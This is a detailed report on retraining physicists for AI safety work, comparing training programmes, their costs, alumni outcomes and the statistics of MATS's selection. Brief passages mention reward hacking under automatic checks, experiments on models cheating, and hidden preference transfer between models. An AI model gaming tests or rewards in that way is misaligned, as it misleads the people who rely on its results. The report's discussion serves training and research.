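Waiting without pay is the postdoc's largest avoidable expense. If she resigns before she applies, the 19 weeks cost her another $26,000, with no guarantee of a place. She would do better to keep her job and study ten hours a week, which gives her 200 hours in 20 weeks. This is slow and tiring, and someone with small children may find it impossible.

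The loss of academic standing is harder to estimate. OpenAI doesn't let residents hold another position, so an assistant professor has to take formal leave. A year away from physics leaves a gap in her publications, and work at a frontier company may not fill it. Yao writes that people who do core research at these companies no longer publish papers. If the move fails, she may return to physics with nothing to show a hiring committee. Papers written for both fields also seem to offer little protection, judging by Mike's in 2024, which served neither.

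But most young physicists have little job security to lose. The nuclear physicist recalls about one permanent post for every 20 people with doctorates. A postdoc who leaves gives up a small chance of a career in physics, and might have had to leave within a few years anyway.

Retraining also brings personal strain, which people tend to underestimate. Brockman spent the holidays of 2018 "beating my head against the machine learning wall" and doubted that he would ever be good at it. Mike compared leaving physics to breaking up with a girlfriend of sixteen years, and insisted that his contract with ARC state that he was joining as a physicist. The policy postmortem's writer stopped because a year was too long to put a life on hold.

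Retraining is harder on senior scientists in all of these ways. A tenured professor who retrains risks a permanent job, a higher salary and a group of students who depend on her. She has also been an expert for longer, so being a beginner again may hurt more. Yet the field needs senior scientists because it is short of supervisors. A stipend of $6,400 a month is unlikely to attract many of them. Paid leave with a guaranteed job to return to, or money to redirect a whole group within the university, would remove much more of the risk.

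## How the training programmes work

A physicist who wants to move into AI safety may lack teaching, a mentor, money for living costs and computing, or a way to reach employers. The programmes differ widely in how much of each they provide. The table sorts them by what a trainee gets because it is hard to tell them apart by name. For example, one organisation's fellowship can pay more than another's residency.

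| Kind of programme | Teaching | Mentor | Money and computing | Route to a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught course | Full timetable | Teaching assistants | Living costs, no pay | Careers talks and introductions |
| Independent fellowship | Occasional seminars | A researcher in the field | Stipend and computing budget | References, often a funded extension |
| Company fellowship | Little | A company researcher | Larger stipend and computing budget | Possible offer, no promise |
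| Company residency | Some time to study | A company researcher | Salary | The main purpose at OpenAI, one of several outcomes at Anthropic |

### ARENA, a taught course

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches the engineering side of safety research to about 30 people at a time. Each course runs for four or five weeks in a London office that several safety organisations share.

Applicants to ARENA fill in a form, which should take at most 90 minutes, then do a coding test and an online interview. ARENA asks for good Python skills and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. It also favours people who are likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development. For the summer course, it chose 35 people from 571 applications. Eight could not come, and one left partway through. The course began eleven weeks after applications closed.

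An optional opening week covers building and training neural networks. Nearly everyone took it in the summer, and it is worth taking for a physicist who has never trained one. The next three weeks cover the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Participants do a project in the last week.

Most days start with a lecture, and then participants work in pairs on prepared programming exercises. They fill in a short form every evening, and a program uses the answers to pair people who work well together. Anyone who gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through a chat channel. Researchers from companies and nonprofits also visit to give talks, usually at least two a week.

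The reinforcement learning week covers much of what Daniel Ziegler spent six weeks on in 2018, and adds methods that companies now use on language models. After the basic definitions, participants write a program that learns by adjusting how likely it is to take each action:

θ_new = θ_old + η A ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the program takes action a in situation s, and η is the learning rate. The advantage, A, is how much better the action turned out than expected, so actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. One lucky game can change the probabilities too much, so the next algorithm, PPO, limits each round of changes. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, if an action began the round with a probability of 10 per cent, PPO stops pushing its probability up once it reaches 12 per cent.

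The week then covers language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score. In a newer variant, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes a test. Reward hacking becomes a problem with this variant.

The GRPO algorithm calculates the advantage by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the scores. If one answer in four passes the test, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The answer that passed gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Someone who has written this code will know to check for that when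 a training run stalls.

LoRA, also on the syllabus, makes such experiments affordable. It leaves the model's large matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. A correction that is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix has about 66,000 numbers to train, or 0.4 per cent as many. A physicist will recognise this as a low-rank approximation and will probably not need it explained.

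That is a lot to cover in five days, and several participants in the summer found the reinforcement learning lectures rushed. Some got through only about half the material in the week on the inner workings of models. Six of the 26 who finished thought the course was too short, mainly because they wanted time to go over what they had learned. The exercises also have known solutions, so participants get less practice than Ziegler did at working out for themselves what has gone wrong.

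For the final project, participants usually choose a paper, reproduce its results and extend them if they have time. ARENA's sample material reproduces a study of how a small language model identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The method is to replace the activity in one part of the network with activity from a different sentence and see whether the answer changes. In the same week, participants hear from people who recruit for safety organisations and can talk privately with former participants who now work in the field.

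ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend. A postdoc on $70,000 who took five weeks of unpaid leave would lose about $6,700. The exercises are free online, so a disciplined physicist could do them at home, although one participant thought the main benefit of the course was the structure and motivation to do them. BlueDot's free course takes only 30 hours, but BlueDot designed it to give people context about the field.

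### MATS and other independent fellowships

Fellowships are for newcomers who already have some of the relevant skills, and they give each fellow a research project. MATS has seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy and biosecurity. Within each track, mentors run "streams", each with its own research agenda.

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS first asked applicants for two answers of 200 to 600 words, the names of two referees and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical-track applicants who passed this stage then took one or two standard tests of coding and research taste, with three to five hours for the coding. Applicants still under consideration ranked the streams they wanted and answered questions set by the mentors. In October the mentors began reading these applications, often adding interviews or tests of their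 own, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS combined the two sets of rankings to decide its offers, due by mid-November.

This system gives unusual candidates a chance, because an applicant needs only one mentor to want her. A mentor who studies learning theory might well prefer a statistical physicist to a better programmer. Applicants to the theory track also skip the central coding test and go straight from the general application to choosing streams. A physicist without much programming experience who applies to the empirical track may fail that test and never reach a mentor who would have liked her.

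MATS fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, or occasionally work remotely. Each has a mentor and a research manager. They attend seminars and workshops, and the programme provides housing, meals, travel and help with a US exchange visitor visa.

MATS has quickly increased its funding for fellows. In the summer of 2026, it gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Fellows in the shorter autumn cohort received $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, according to MATS. For January, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend over 12 weeks and, in technical streams, up to $16,000 a month for computing. A technical fellow could use $48,000 of computing, four times the summer budget, though few may reach the limit. Coding agents that run several experiments at once probably explain some of the increase in computing budgets.

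Fellows can apply to continue for 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 per cent of those who apply succeed. The extension now pays $7,680 a month, 20 per cent more than the fellowship. A postdoc who did the fellowship and a six-month extension would receive about $65,300 and give up about $51,200 of a $70,000 salary, leaving her about $14,000 ahead. Ten weeks of unpaid study beforehand would cost her nearly all of that.

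LASR Labs, in the same London building as ARENA, runs a similar fellowship that lasts 13 weeks. It pays participants £11,000 and covers food, office space and travel, and they must work there in person. Pivotal, also in that building, and ERA, in Cambridge, run broadly similar fellowships.

### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began its Fellows programme in early 2025, after about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. Under the first terms, fellows worked for six months at $2,100 a week, and each was supposed to become first or joint first author of a paper. By mid-2026 the fellowship lasted four months and paid $3,850 a week, which raised weekly pay by 83 per cent but the total stipend by only about a fifth. A copy of a newer advertisement, for January's economics and policy fellows, lists a stipend of $4,615 a week.

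Applicants go through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that Nate Thomas runs, handles recruitment and hosts the American fellows. Unlike in a typical academic job, mentors at Anthropic pitch project ideas to the accepted fellows, who choose one and help to shape it. This suits newcomers, who seldom know yet which questions are worth asking, better than people who arrive with their own theories.

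Fellows are not employees, and Anthropic does not promise them a job afterwards. They mostly work with open models and the public interfaces available to any customer. This limits their research less than one might expect. The main inoculation-prompting experiments on cheating used an open model. In another project, fellows gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, but only when both had started as the same base model. The experiment requires models that researchers can retrain, but nothing secret. Studying how a company's newest model changed during training would be much harder from outside.

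In April OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship on similar lines, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, a mentor, computing support and, if they want one, a desk at Constellation. OpenAI gives them credits for its public interface but no access to internal systems, and expects a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. The fields it names include computer science, social science and cybersecurity but not physics, though OpenAI says it cares more about research ability than credentials. Applications closed 19 weeks before the start, the same wait that MATS applicants have.

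### OpenAI's residency

OpenAI's residents have salaried jobs from the first day. The company previously ran two programmes, Scholars and Fellows. According to Jacqueline Hehir, the residency's manager, Fellows was for people in neighbouring sciences and Scholars was for people pursuing doctorates or other higher degrees. More than 700 people applied for the eight Scholars places in 2018. In 2022 OpenAI merged the two programmes into the Residency, moved away from a taught curriculum and put residents to work on its teams' current projects.

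Hehir told the information session at OpenAI that she had no formal education or employment requirements, but wanted to see earlier research, preferably on a personal website or in public code, and some experience writing software with others. The interviews test mathematics and especially coding, and she urged applicants who had never done an industry coding interview to practise. The company then matches each resident to a team. One resident who took a permanent job had studied mathematics and spent several years at hedge funds, doing work that already involved a good deal of engineering.

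OpenAI had between 10 and 20 residents at any time. They worked in San Francisco and received help relocating and getting permission to work. They did not compete with each other for permanent jobs. OpenAI hoped to keep all of them but did not keep every one.

The main drawback for AI safety is that residents can join any part of the research organisation. Hehir's examples were the teams behind image and video generation and the models for ChatGPT. A physicist who wants to do safety research would have to be matched to a safety team, and one matched elsewhere will probably do capabilities research. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) presents the programme as a way to find talent outside an industry in which companies were making enormous offers for each other's staff.

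It is also unclear whether the programme will continue. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) advertised the same six months of full-time employment under senior researchers. That advertisement has closed, and Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, has found no open round since. OpenAI may yet announce one for 2027, but it would be risky for a physicist to resign expecting it.

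### Routes for established scientists

All of these programmes put experienced scientists back in a junior role, at least for a few months. Two new programmes are designed to avoid this.

The Anthropic Residency is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and very senior engineers. They need no background in machine learning. In the round that closed on 22 November 2026, Anthropic offered placements of six weeks, three months or six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Each resident gets a mentor, time for private study, a computing budget and access to frontier models. Anthropic prefers people to come to San Francisco but will consider remote work, especially for short placements.

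Anthropic argues that AI research increasingly depends on setting a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields are often already very good at this. The evidence on research taste does not justify that much optimism. The programme's design is more cautious, because residents begin with problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. Neel Nanda similarly advises beginners to borrow a problem from a mentor.

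The three lengths also serve different purposes. A physicist who has never trained a neural network needs five to ten weeks of study before she can do much, so a six-week placement can only be a trial. It might still be enough for her to decide whether to leave physics, and for Anthropic to decide whether it wants to hire her. Six months could be enough for her to learn the basics and start a real project.

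MATS also has a longer residency with less teaching. It lasts 6 to 24 months, takes up to 30 people a year and pays between $155,000 and $285,000, presumably per year. The first intake starts in early 2027. The Bridge track is for experienced people from neighbouring fields who are new to safety but not to research, including academics who want to use a sabbatical to redirect their research. Another track is for researchers who want a two-year staff post, and a third is for people founding an organisation or starting a new research agenda.

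Several details seem intended for older applicants. The residency comes with health insurance and a pension, has no fixed cap on computing, and offers up to $25,000 for relocation, which can cover a partner and children. Residents can work remotely up to two thirds of the time. Applicants submit one substantial piece of work and the names of two referees, and must explain what they would do if MATS turned them down. According to MATS, shortlisted applicants then have an interview or a paid work test.

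Residents control their own research and have access to a network of mentors, but MATS does not mention an assigned mentor or a taught syllabus. A machine-learning professor moving into safety could start at once, but a condensed-matter physicist would not yet know how to use that freedom and should probably take a course first.

Another option is a grant, which lets a scientist keep her current post. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, funds alignment research in several disciplines with grants of up to £1 million. Such a grant suits a professor who wants to redirect her group, because she can pay students and postdocs to work with her. But applicants need a research proposal that convinces specialists, which is difficult for someone who has yet to learn the field.

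### Scientists hired for what they already know

Anthropic's STEM Fellows programme has a different purpose from the retraining schemes it resembles. It brought scientists and engineers to San Francisco from 15 June to 15 September 2026 and paid them about $3,800 a week. They needed a finished or nearly finished doctorate, or equivalent research experience. Machine-learning experience was optional.

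Anthropic wanted these fellows to find where Claude was weak in their subjects and improve it there. In one of its examples, a materials scientist notices that Claude reasons badly about phase stability, which is whether a material keeps its structure under given conditions. To close the gap, she builds a pipeline that produces tasks on predicting the properties of materials. In another, a climate scientist connects Claude to atmospheric modelling tools.

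This is capabilities research, since its purpose is to make the model better at science. A physicist can do it without becoming a machine-learning researcher, which may be why only a month passed between the deadline and the first day. She would pick up some skills that safety teams also want, especially how to write tests that a model can't pass by cheating. Whether she used them for safety would depend on her next job.

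Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* extends the idea to philosophers, economists, lawyers, and policy and cognitive scientists. It pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, compared with about $66,000 for four months at the STEM rate. Anthropic wants people with a doctorate or similar experience who already use Claude for both programmes, so formal qualifications don't explain the difference in pay.

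### What one trainee costs

An Anthropic safety fellow costs about $125,000 for four months, not counting mentors' time. Pay of $3,850 a week comes to a little more than $65,000, and computing adds $60,000, at about $15,000 a month. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the same figure for pay. If the January safety fellows get the $4,615 a week offered to economics and policy fellows, each will cost about $140,000.

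| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing | Pay plus computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical streams | 12 weeks | $19,200 | Up to $48,000 | Up to $67,200 |
| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 | 4 months | About $65,000 | About $60,000 | About $125,000 |
| OpenAI Residency, 2026 | 6 months | About $105,000 | No separate figure | |
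| Anthropic Residency | 6 months | $175,000–$250,000 | No separate figure | |

The OpenAI figure is based on the assumption that the $210,000 package Granted AI lists is an annual rate. The MATS totals don't include housing, meals, travel, offices or research managers. These costs could easily add a third or more to the summer figure.

If a mentor costs $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, and spends three hours a week on each fellow, four months of supervision adds $13,000, about a tenth of the fellow's other costs. But salary is a poor measure of the value of mentors' time, because the field can't simply hire more experienced mentors at that price. The $160 million grant to Resolution would pay for nearly 1,300 Anthropic fellowships if there were enough mentors to supervise them.

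No budget includes the time people spend applying. If all 571 applicants to ARENA's summer course spent the full 90 minutes on the form, they spent 857 hours in total, or 33 hours for each person who finished the course, not counting coding tests and interviews. Each MATS applicant can spend much longer, since the general application takes a few hours and the coding test up to five more.

### Which programmes suit a mid-career physicist

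ARENA is a sensible start for a physicist who can code but has never trained a neural network. Of the 26 people who finished the summer course, 12 had or were working towards doctorates, in fields including particle physics and neuroscience. Earlier courses had more mid-career software engineers. Five unpaid weeks are difficult for someone with a mortgage, but the summer course ran from late May to late June, when many academics have no teaching.

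The ordinary fellowships suit students and postdocs best, more because the positions are junior than because of the pay. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, which is more than many physics professors earn. But its fellowship requires no doctorate or previous publications, and *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), from the careers office of USC's Viterbi engineering school, recommends it especially to students graduating in December. A professor who joins may have a mentor younger than some of her former students, though some people won't mind that and should apply.

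The 12-week MATS fellowship pays the equivalent of $76,800 a year, roughly a postdoc's salary, and is short enough to fit into a sabbatical. Its theory track is the best of the fellowships for physicists whose strengths are mathematical. For physicists who want to run experiments, the main obstacle will probably be the coding test, whatever they have published.

Foreign scientists may be unable to join some programmes because they lack permission to work. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, so a foreign physicist whose American visa ties her to her university would need separate permission. The STEM programme also required existing permission to work in the United States. MATS helps with visas for both its fellowship and its residency.

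The Anthropic Residency is, on paper, the best fit for a scientist who has run a group for ten years, because it offers a senior salary, a mentor and time to learn. An assistant professor could ask for three months over a summer and see how far she gets before giving up her post. If she wants to change fields permanently, she will probably have to relocate, because most of Anthropic's full-time research jobs are in San Francisco.

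## What the programmes' results show

Suppose a physicist finishes a fellowship and a year later has a job on a safety team. The fellowship may have taught her skills she needed for the job, or she may have been someone who would have got such a job anyway. The fellowship may also have left her no better at research but given her a referee whom employers trust and a name on her résumé that they recognise.

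A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If good results come from whom the programme admits rather than what it teaches, they are a selection effect. For example, a school that admits only children who already read fluently will have good readers at the end of the year even if it teaches them nothing.

Whether more places are worth funding depends on which explanation is right. If fellowships teach well, more places produce more researchers. If they mostly select, the extra places go to weaker applicants, and a good entrance test would identify the strong ones for less money. The value of credentials is harder to judge because it depends on hiring conditions. When twenty good candidates compete for one post, a reference may help a fellow get it but doesn't add a researcher to the field. But some safety teams leave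 posts empty because they can't tell which applicants could work alone, and there a trusted mentor's reference can add a researcher.

### Comparisons that would separate them

A programme could measure the effect of its teaching by giving fellows similar research tasks at the start and the end, and giving the same tasks to people who spent those months studying alone. It could measure the effect of its credential by showing employers anonymous work samples and seeing whether they still preferred its alumni's work.

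To measure how much of its fellows' success comes from selection, a programme would have to follow the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later, and so do 60 of the 100 applicants ranked just below them, the programme can claim credit for about 20 of the 80. Some of those 60 will have done a different fellowship, so the effect of doing any fellowship rather than none could be larger. A lottery among borderline applicants would give a better estimate, because the two groups would then differ only by chance.

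The programmes publish where their alumni work and how much the alumni think the programme helped, but none appears to have published any of these comparisons.

### What alumni say

The most complete published survey covers the first four MATS programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. In early to mid-2024, MATS received answers from 72 alumni, 46 per cent of the total. Of those who answered, 49 per cent were working or interning in alignment or control (giving models the right goals, or limiting the harm they can do if their goals are wrong). Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. The usually quoted figure of 78 per cent combines these two groups.

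The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of alumni, which means there were about 157 alumni and 85 didn't answer. About 56 of the respondents, or 78 per cent, were in safety research. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the other 85 were in safety research, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. It is probably somewhat below 78 per cent, since people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

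"Independent research" covers both people who had grants and published regularly and people who may have been between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions "for years now" and had found living on short grants too stressful.

The survey contains only the alumni's own estimates of what would have happened without the programme. Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or after it, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Asked about MATS's influence on this work, 78 per cent said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and far fewer alumni reported specific effects. Fourteen per cent thought MATS had brought publication forward by one to six months, 10 per cent by more than six, and 8 per cent thought it had made the work much better.

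The largest effects, if they are real, come from a few people who started organisations. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which now tests models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Another, a founder of Timaeus, guessed that something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. An average over 72 alumni does not show cases like these, and a single organisation that would otherwise not exist could justify running a whole cohort.

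MATS found that 54 per cent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round. Of those who gave details, 64 per cent, or at most about 25 people, accepted an offer. When asked how MATS had helped, 49 per cent mentioned better research or technical skills and 38 per cent mentioned credentials that employers could recognise. Those figures are too close, and the sample too small, to show whether skills or credentials mattered more.

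Eighty-two per cent of alumni said that their fellow participants had contributed a large part of the programme's value, compared with 72 per cent who said the same of mentors. If they are right, a good part of the benefit doesn't take up mentors' time, and a programme could expand somewhat faster than its supply of mentors. But peers may be so valuable partly because each of them has a good mentor and passes on what they learn.

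Not everyone benefited. One engineer thought they would have improved more by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another respondent came away feeling they had no place in the field.

### Later figures from MATS and Anthropic

In a 2026 mailing to potential applicants, MATS said that 80 per cent of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and 10 per cent had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. MATS counted only people who finished before 2025. This allows alumni time to settle into work, but excludes the later cohorts, who have had to look for jobs alongside thousands of other fellows. MATS also didn't explain in the mailing how it arrived at the percentages.

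Figures from soon after a programme are lower. In spring 2024, 36 fellows, whom MATS had selected twice, did the funded extension. MATS reports that within five months, 61 per cent of them worked full time on AI safety and another 22 per cent did some safety-related work.

Anthropic has published differing figures for its Fellows programme. In a job advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, it wrote that over 40 per cent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer and over 80 per cent had produced papers. By the autumn, when there had been more than 200 fellows since early 2025, Anthropic reported on its programme page that over 35 per cent had joined the company and over 65 per cent had published. The two pages needn't conflict, because some people decline offers and some papers take months to appear. Later cohorts may also have done less well, or not yet finished writing.

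Anthropic also uses the fellowship as a four-month trial of potential staff. The share who join the company therefore depends on the number of open posts as well as on how much the fellows have learned.

An outside researcher went through the public profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal, and found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. About 12 per cent had done one before and 11 per cent did one after. So if each programme reports its own successes, some people count as a success two or three times. The researcher warned that the estimates of who works in AI safety were quick, used AI tools to extract the data and relied on personal judgement about which jobs count. Several of the programmes train people for policy or journalism, so the totals don't describe technical researchers alone.

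Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people already in the field, and over 60 per cent named a particular project, such as a course or fellowship, among the most important influences on their path, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team behind the survey, cites this as evidence that past efforts had large and predictable effects. The survey is evidence that programmes influenced many of the people who now work on AI safety, but it can't show how often participants go on to such work, because it left out those who never found work in the field.

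### An unsigned analysis of MATS's applications

An unsigned website generated on 10 May 2026 gives much more detailed figures in 31 analyses of how MATS selects fellows. It very probably comes from inside MATS (2026), because it uses applicants' scores and mentors' private ratings from several cohorts and recommends changes for the next one. But it is hosted on a general web-hosting service rather than MATS's own site, so it is best read as an internal working document that MATS may not endorse. Its technical notes mention an instruction file of the kind that Anthropic's coding agent reads, so an agent probably did much of the work. That could explain why several of the written summaries contradict the tables beneath them. The tables are more trustworthy, though they have oddities too.

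In 2025, 123 alumni answered another voluntary survey, and MATS wrote in its summary that they credited connections and a stronger résumé more often than direct skill development. But in the table, skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The summary is right only if the last three are combined, for a total of 75. Another table in the same analysis shows about four in five respondents working at frontier companies, which is hard to believe given any other count of where MATS alumni work.

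The website also has data on publications, which come from a tracker rather than from the alumni themselves. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists separately the fellows who stopped after the main programme and those who went on to an extension:

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
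| Seventh | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Fellows with an extension published at a higher rate in every cohort. This could be because they had more months of mentoring, because MATS had chosen them partly on the strength of their first few months, or because they had longer to find co-authors. The table fits all three explanations equally well. The lower rates in the eighth cohort may only mean that its fellows have had less time to publish, and in the ninth just 12 of 87 had published when the analysis appeared.

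### How the scoring treats a physicist

For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS. A language model scored their materials, roughly the top 600 went on to the mentors, and about 120 received offers. On the empirical track, MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 · m · R + 0.35 · (0.5 L + 0.3 S + 0.2 M) + 0.15 · P

R stands for research skill, L for machine learning, S for software engineering, M for mathematics and P for soft skills such as communication. The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's research is directly relevant to the projects she wants, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.6 if distant.

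MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives scores from 0 to 4, but this example uses marks out of ten because they are easier to follow. An imaginary physicist has 9 for research, 4 for machine learning, 6 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Her technical mark is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10, or 5.8. If MATS treats her research as distant, her total is 2.7 + 2.03 + 1.05, or 5.8. If it treats her research as adjacent, the research term rises from 2.7 to 3.8 and the total to 6.9. A machine-learning student with 6 for research, 8 for machine learning and 7 for everything else gets full weight for his research and scores 6.7.

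The physicist scores above or below the student depending on whether the scorer labels her "distant" or "adjacent". Moving from distant to adjacent gains her 1.1 points, slightly more than she would gain by raising her machine-learning mark from 4 to the maximum of 10. A small research project close to a mentor's interests would therefore help her more than another course, if it led the scorer to change the label.

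MATS chose the weights by judgement. The analysis also worked out which weights would best predict the mentors' actual choices, using 480 applicants who had reached the mentors, 65 of whom at least one mentor picked. Research got 0.57, mathematics 0.23, software 0.15, soft skills 0.05 and machine learning nothing. Applied to the same two people, these weights put the physicist ahead even if her research counts as distant:

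| | Physicist, research distant | Physicist, research adjacent | Machine-learning student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's weights | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Weights fitted to mentors' choices | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.4 |

This is encouraging for physicists, but the fitted weights predicted choices only slightly better than the official ones, and with so few people the difference could be chance. Mentors may still care about machine learning despite its weight of zero, because most of these applicants had already passed a bar that rewards it, and the mentors may have been choosing among people who all knew enough. The overview, MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, wrongly says that mathematics mattered less than the official weights suggest, when the table shows that it mattered more than three times as much.

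The averages also hide large differences in what mentors look for. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was the best predictor of whom interpretability mentors would pick, followed by relevant research. Mentors working on control cared more about software engineering and soft skills. According to the summary, a high mathematics mark counted strongly against applicants with control mentors, but the table shows a small positive effect. A theoretical physicist applying to the empirical track should therefore look first at interpretability.

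Mentors sometimes take people whom the formula rejects. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors picked eight of the fourteen applicants who fell below the score bar but had already trained with one of the mentors. Either the mentors had seen something that a résumé doesn't show, or they preferred people they knew. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a fellow who joined the stream run by OpenAI's safety team this autumn says their résumé showed no machine-learning experience when they applied.

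### A coding test that predicted admission

Predicting whom mentors will pick is easier than predicting who will do good research. MATS gave applicants to three cohorts the same timed test from the assessment company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that, in random pairs of one applicant who got through the whole selection process and one who didn't, the successful applicant had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the cohort. Yet among fellows, the correlation between test scores and mentors' later ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

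The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but these correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because ratings exist only for people whom the test helped to select. Suppose a programme marks a test and a reference out of ten each and admits everyone with a total of at least 14, and that good research depends equally on both. A fellow who got 5 on the test must have got at least 9 for the reference, while a fellow who got 10 on the test may have got only 4. Fellows with a total of exactly 14 will on average do equally good research whatever their test scores, so the test will look useless among them, even though dropping it would make the cohort worse.

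MATS still uses a coding test, but a longer one. The longer test may be closer to actual research, though nobody has the ratings to check this yet.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream with its own five-hour research-engineering task, which 87 applicants completed for summer 2026. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no relationship between their results and MATS's overall score. Mathematics marks were, if anything, negatively related to task results. When an applicant from the top half on the task was paired at random with one from the bottom half, the one from the top half had the higher mathematics mark only about a third of the time. This needn't mean that mathematics makes people worse engineers, because strong mathematicians could pass the earlier selection stage with weaker engineering skills, which the task then exposed. Physicists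 are likely to have the same combination of strong mathematics and weaker engineering.

All the information in an application combined explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* summarises this as less than 25 per cent, but its own table gives higher figures for two of the three. The percentages overstate how well applications could have predicted ratings, because each is based on only 55 to 67 fellows. A statistical model given seven irrelevant facts about 55 people would on average appear to explain about 13 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The 8 per cent comes from a model that used fewer facts, and is roughly what chance would produce.

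Mentors rate fellows separately on subject skill, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single overall impression accounts for most of the variation in all four ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate everything about the fellow highly. Some of the apparent failure to predict performance may therefore be due to imprecise ratings.

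The evidence also conflicts on whether fellows are getting better. MATS admitted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that measures such as mentors' ratings have consistently risen. But in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the average rating stays between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten for four cohorts in a row. Mentors may be comparing each fellow with others they have had recently, which would keep the average flat however much the fellows improved. If the ratings are comparable over time, tougher selection has improved the quality of fellows very little. The ratings do offer some reassurance that fellows haven't got worse as the programme has grown.

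Programmes can learn more about their selection by sometimes admitting applicants regardless of their scores. Yale EA, a student effective altruism group, found over two years that interview scores did not predict how engaged applicants became in its discussion fellowship. It could check only the people it had admitted, so one autumn it admitted everyone it had interviewed. MATS can't do that with 2,200 applicants, but it could compare the 120 or so people offered places for summer 2026 with the roughly 63 on its waiting list. It would only have to write to the people on the waiting list to ask what they are doing, and count separately anyone who later got in. If 80 per cent of the fellows and 60 per cent of the others were in AI safety two years later, the margin of error on the gap would be about 14 points. One cohort would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points but not one of 10.

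### Alumni who went to work on capabilities

Some people object that the programmes train capabilities researchers with charities' money. In its 2024 report, MATS first put the share of alumni in capabilities work at 7 per cent, then corrected it to 1.4 per cent, or one person in 72. The original figure included two people from later cohorts and two who had answered after the cut-off date. Including the two late respondents would give three of 74, or 4.1 per cent, but MATS considers that figure misleading because other late answers are also missing. Of those three, one was on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Another combined pretraining with alignment there, and the third worked with safety-minded start-ups, which is hardly capabilities research.

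Other estimates are higher. The researcher who built the dataset of 647 fellows guessed that about 4.5 per cent of them worked at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. MATS staff have since said that about eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80 per cent work in safety, about 10 per cent would work in capabilities, seven times the figure in the corrected survey.

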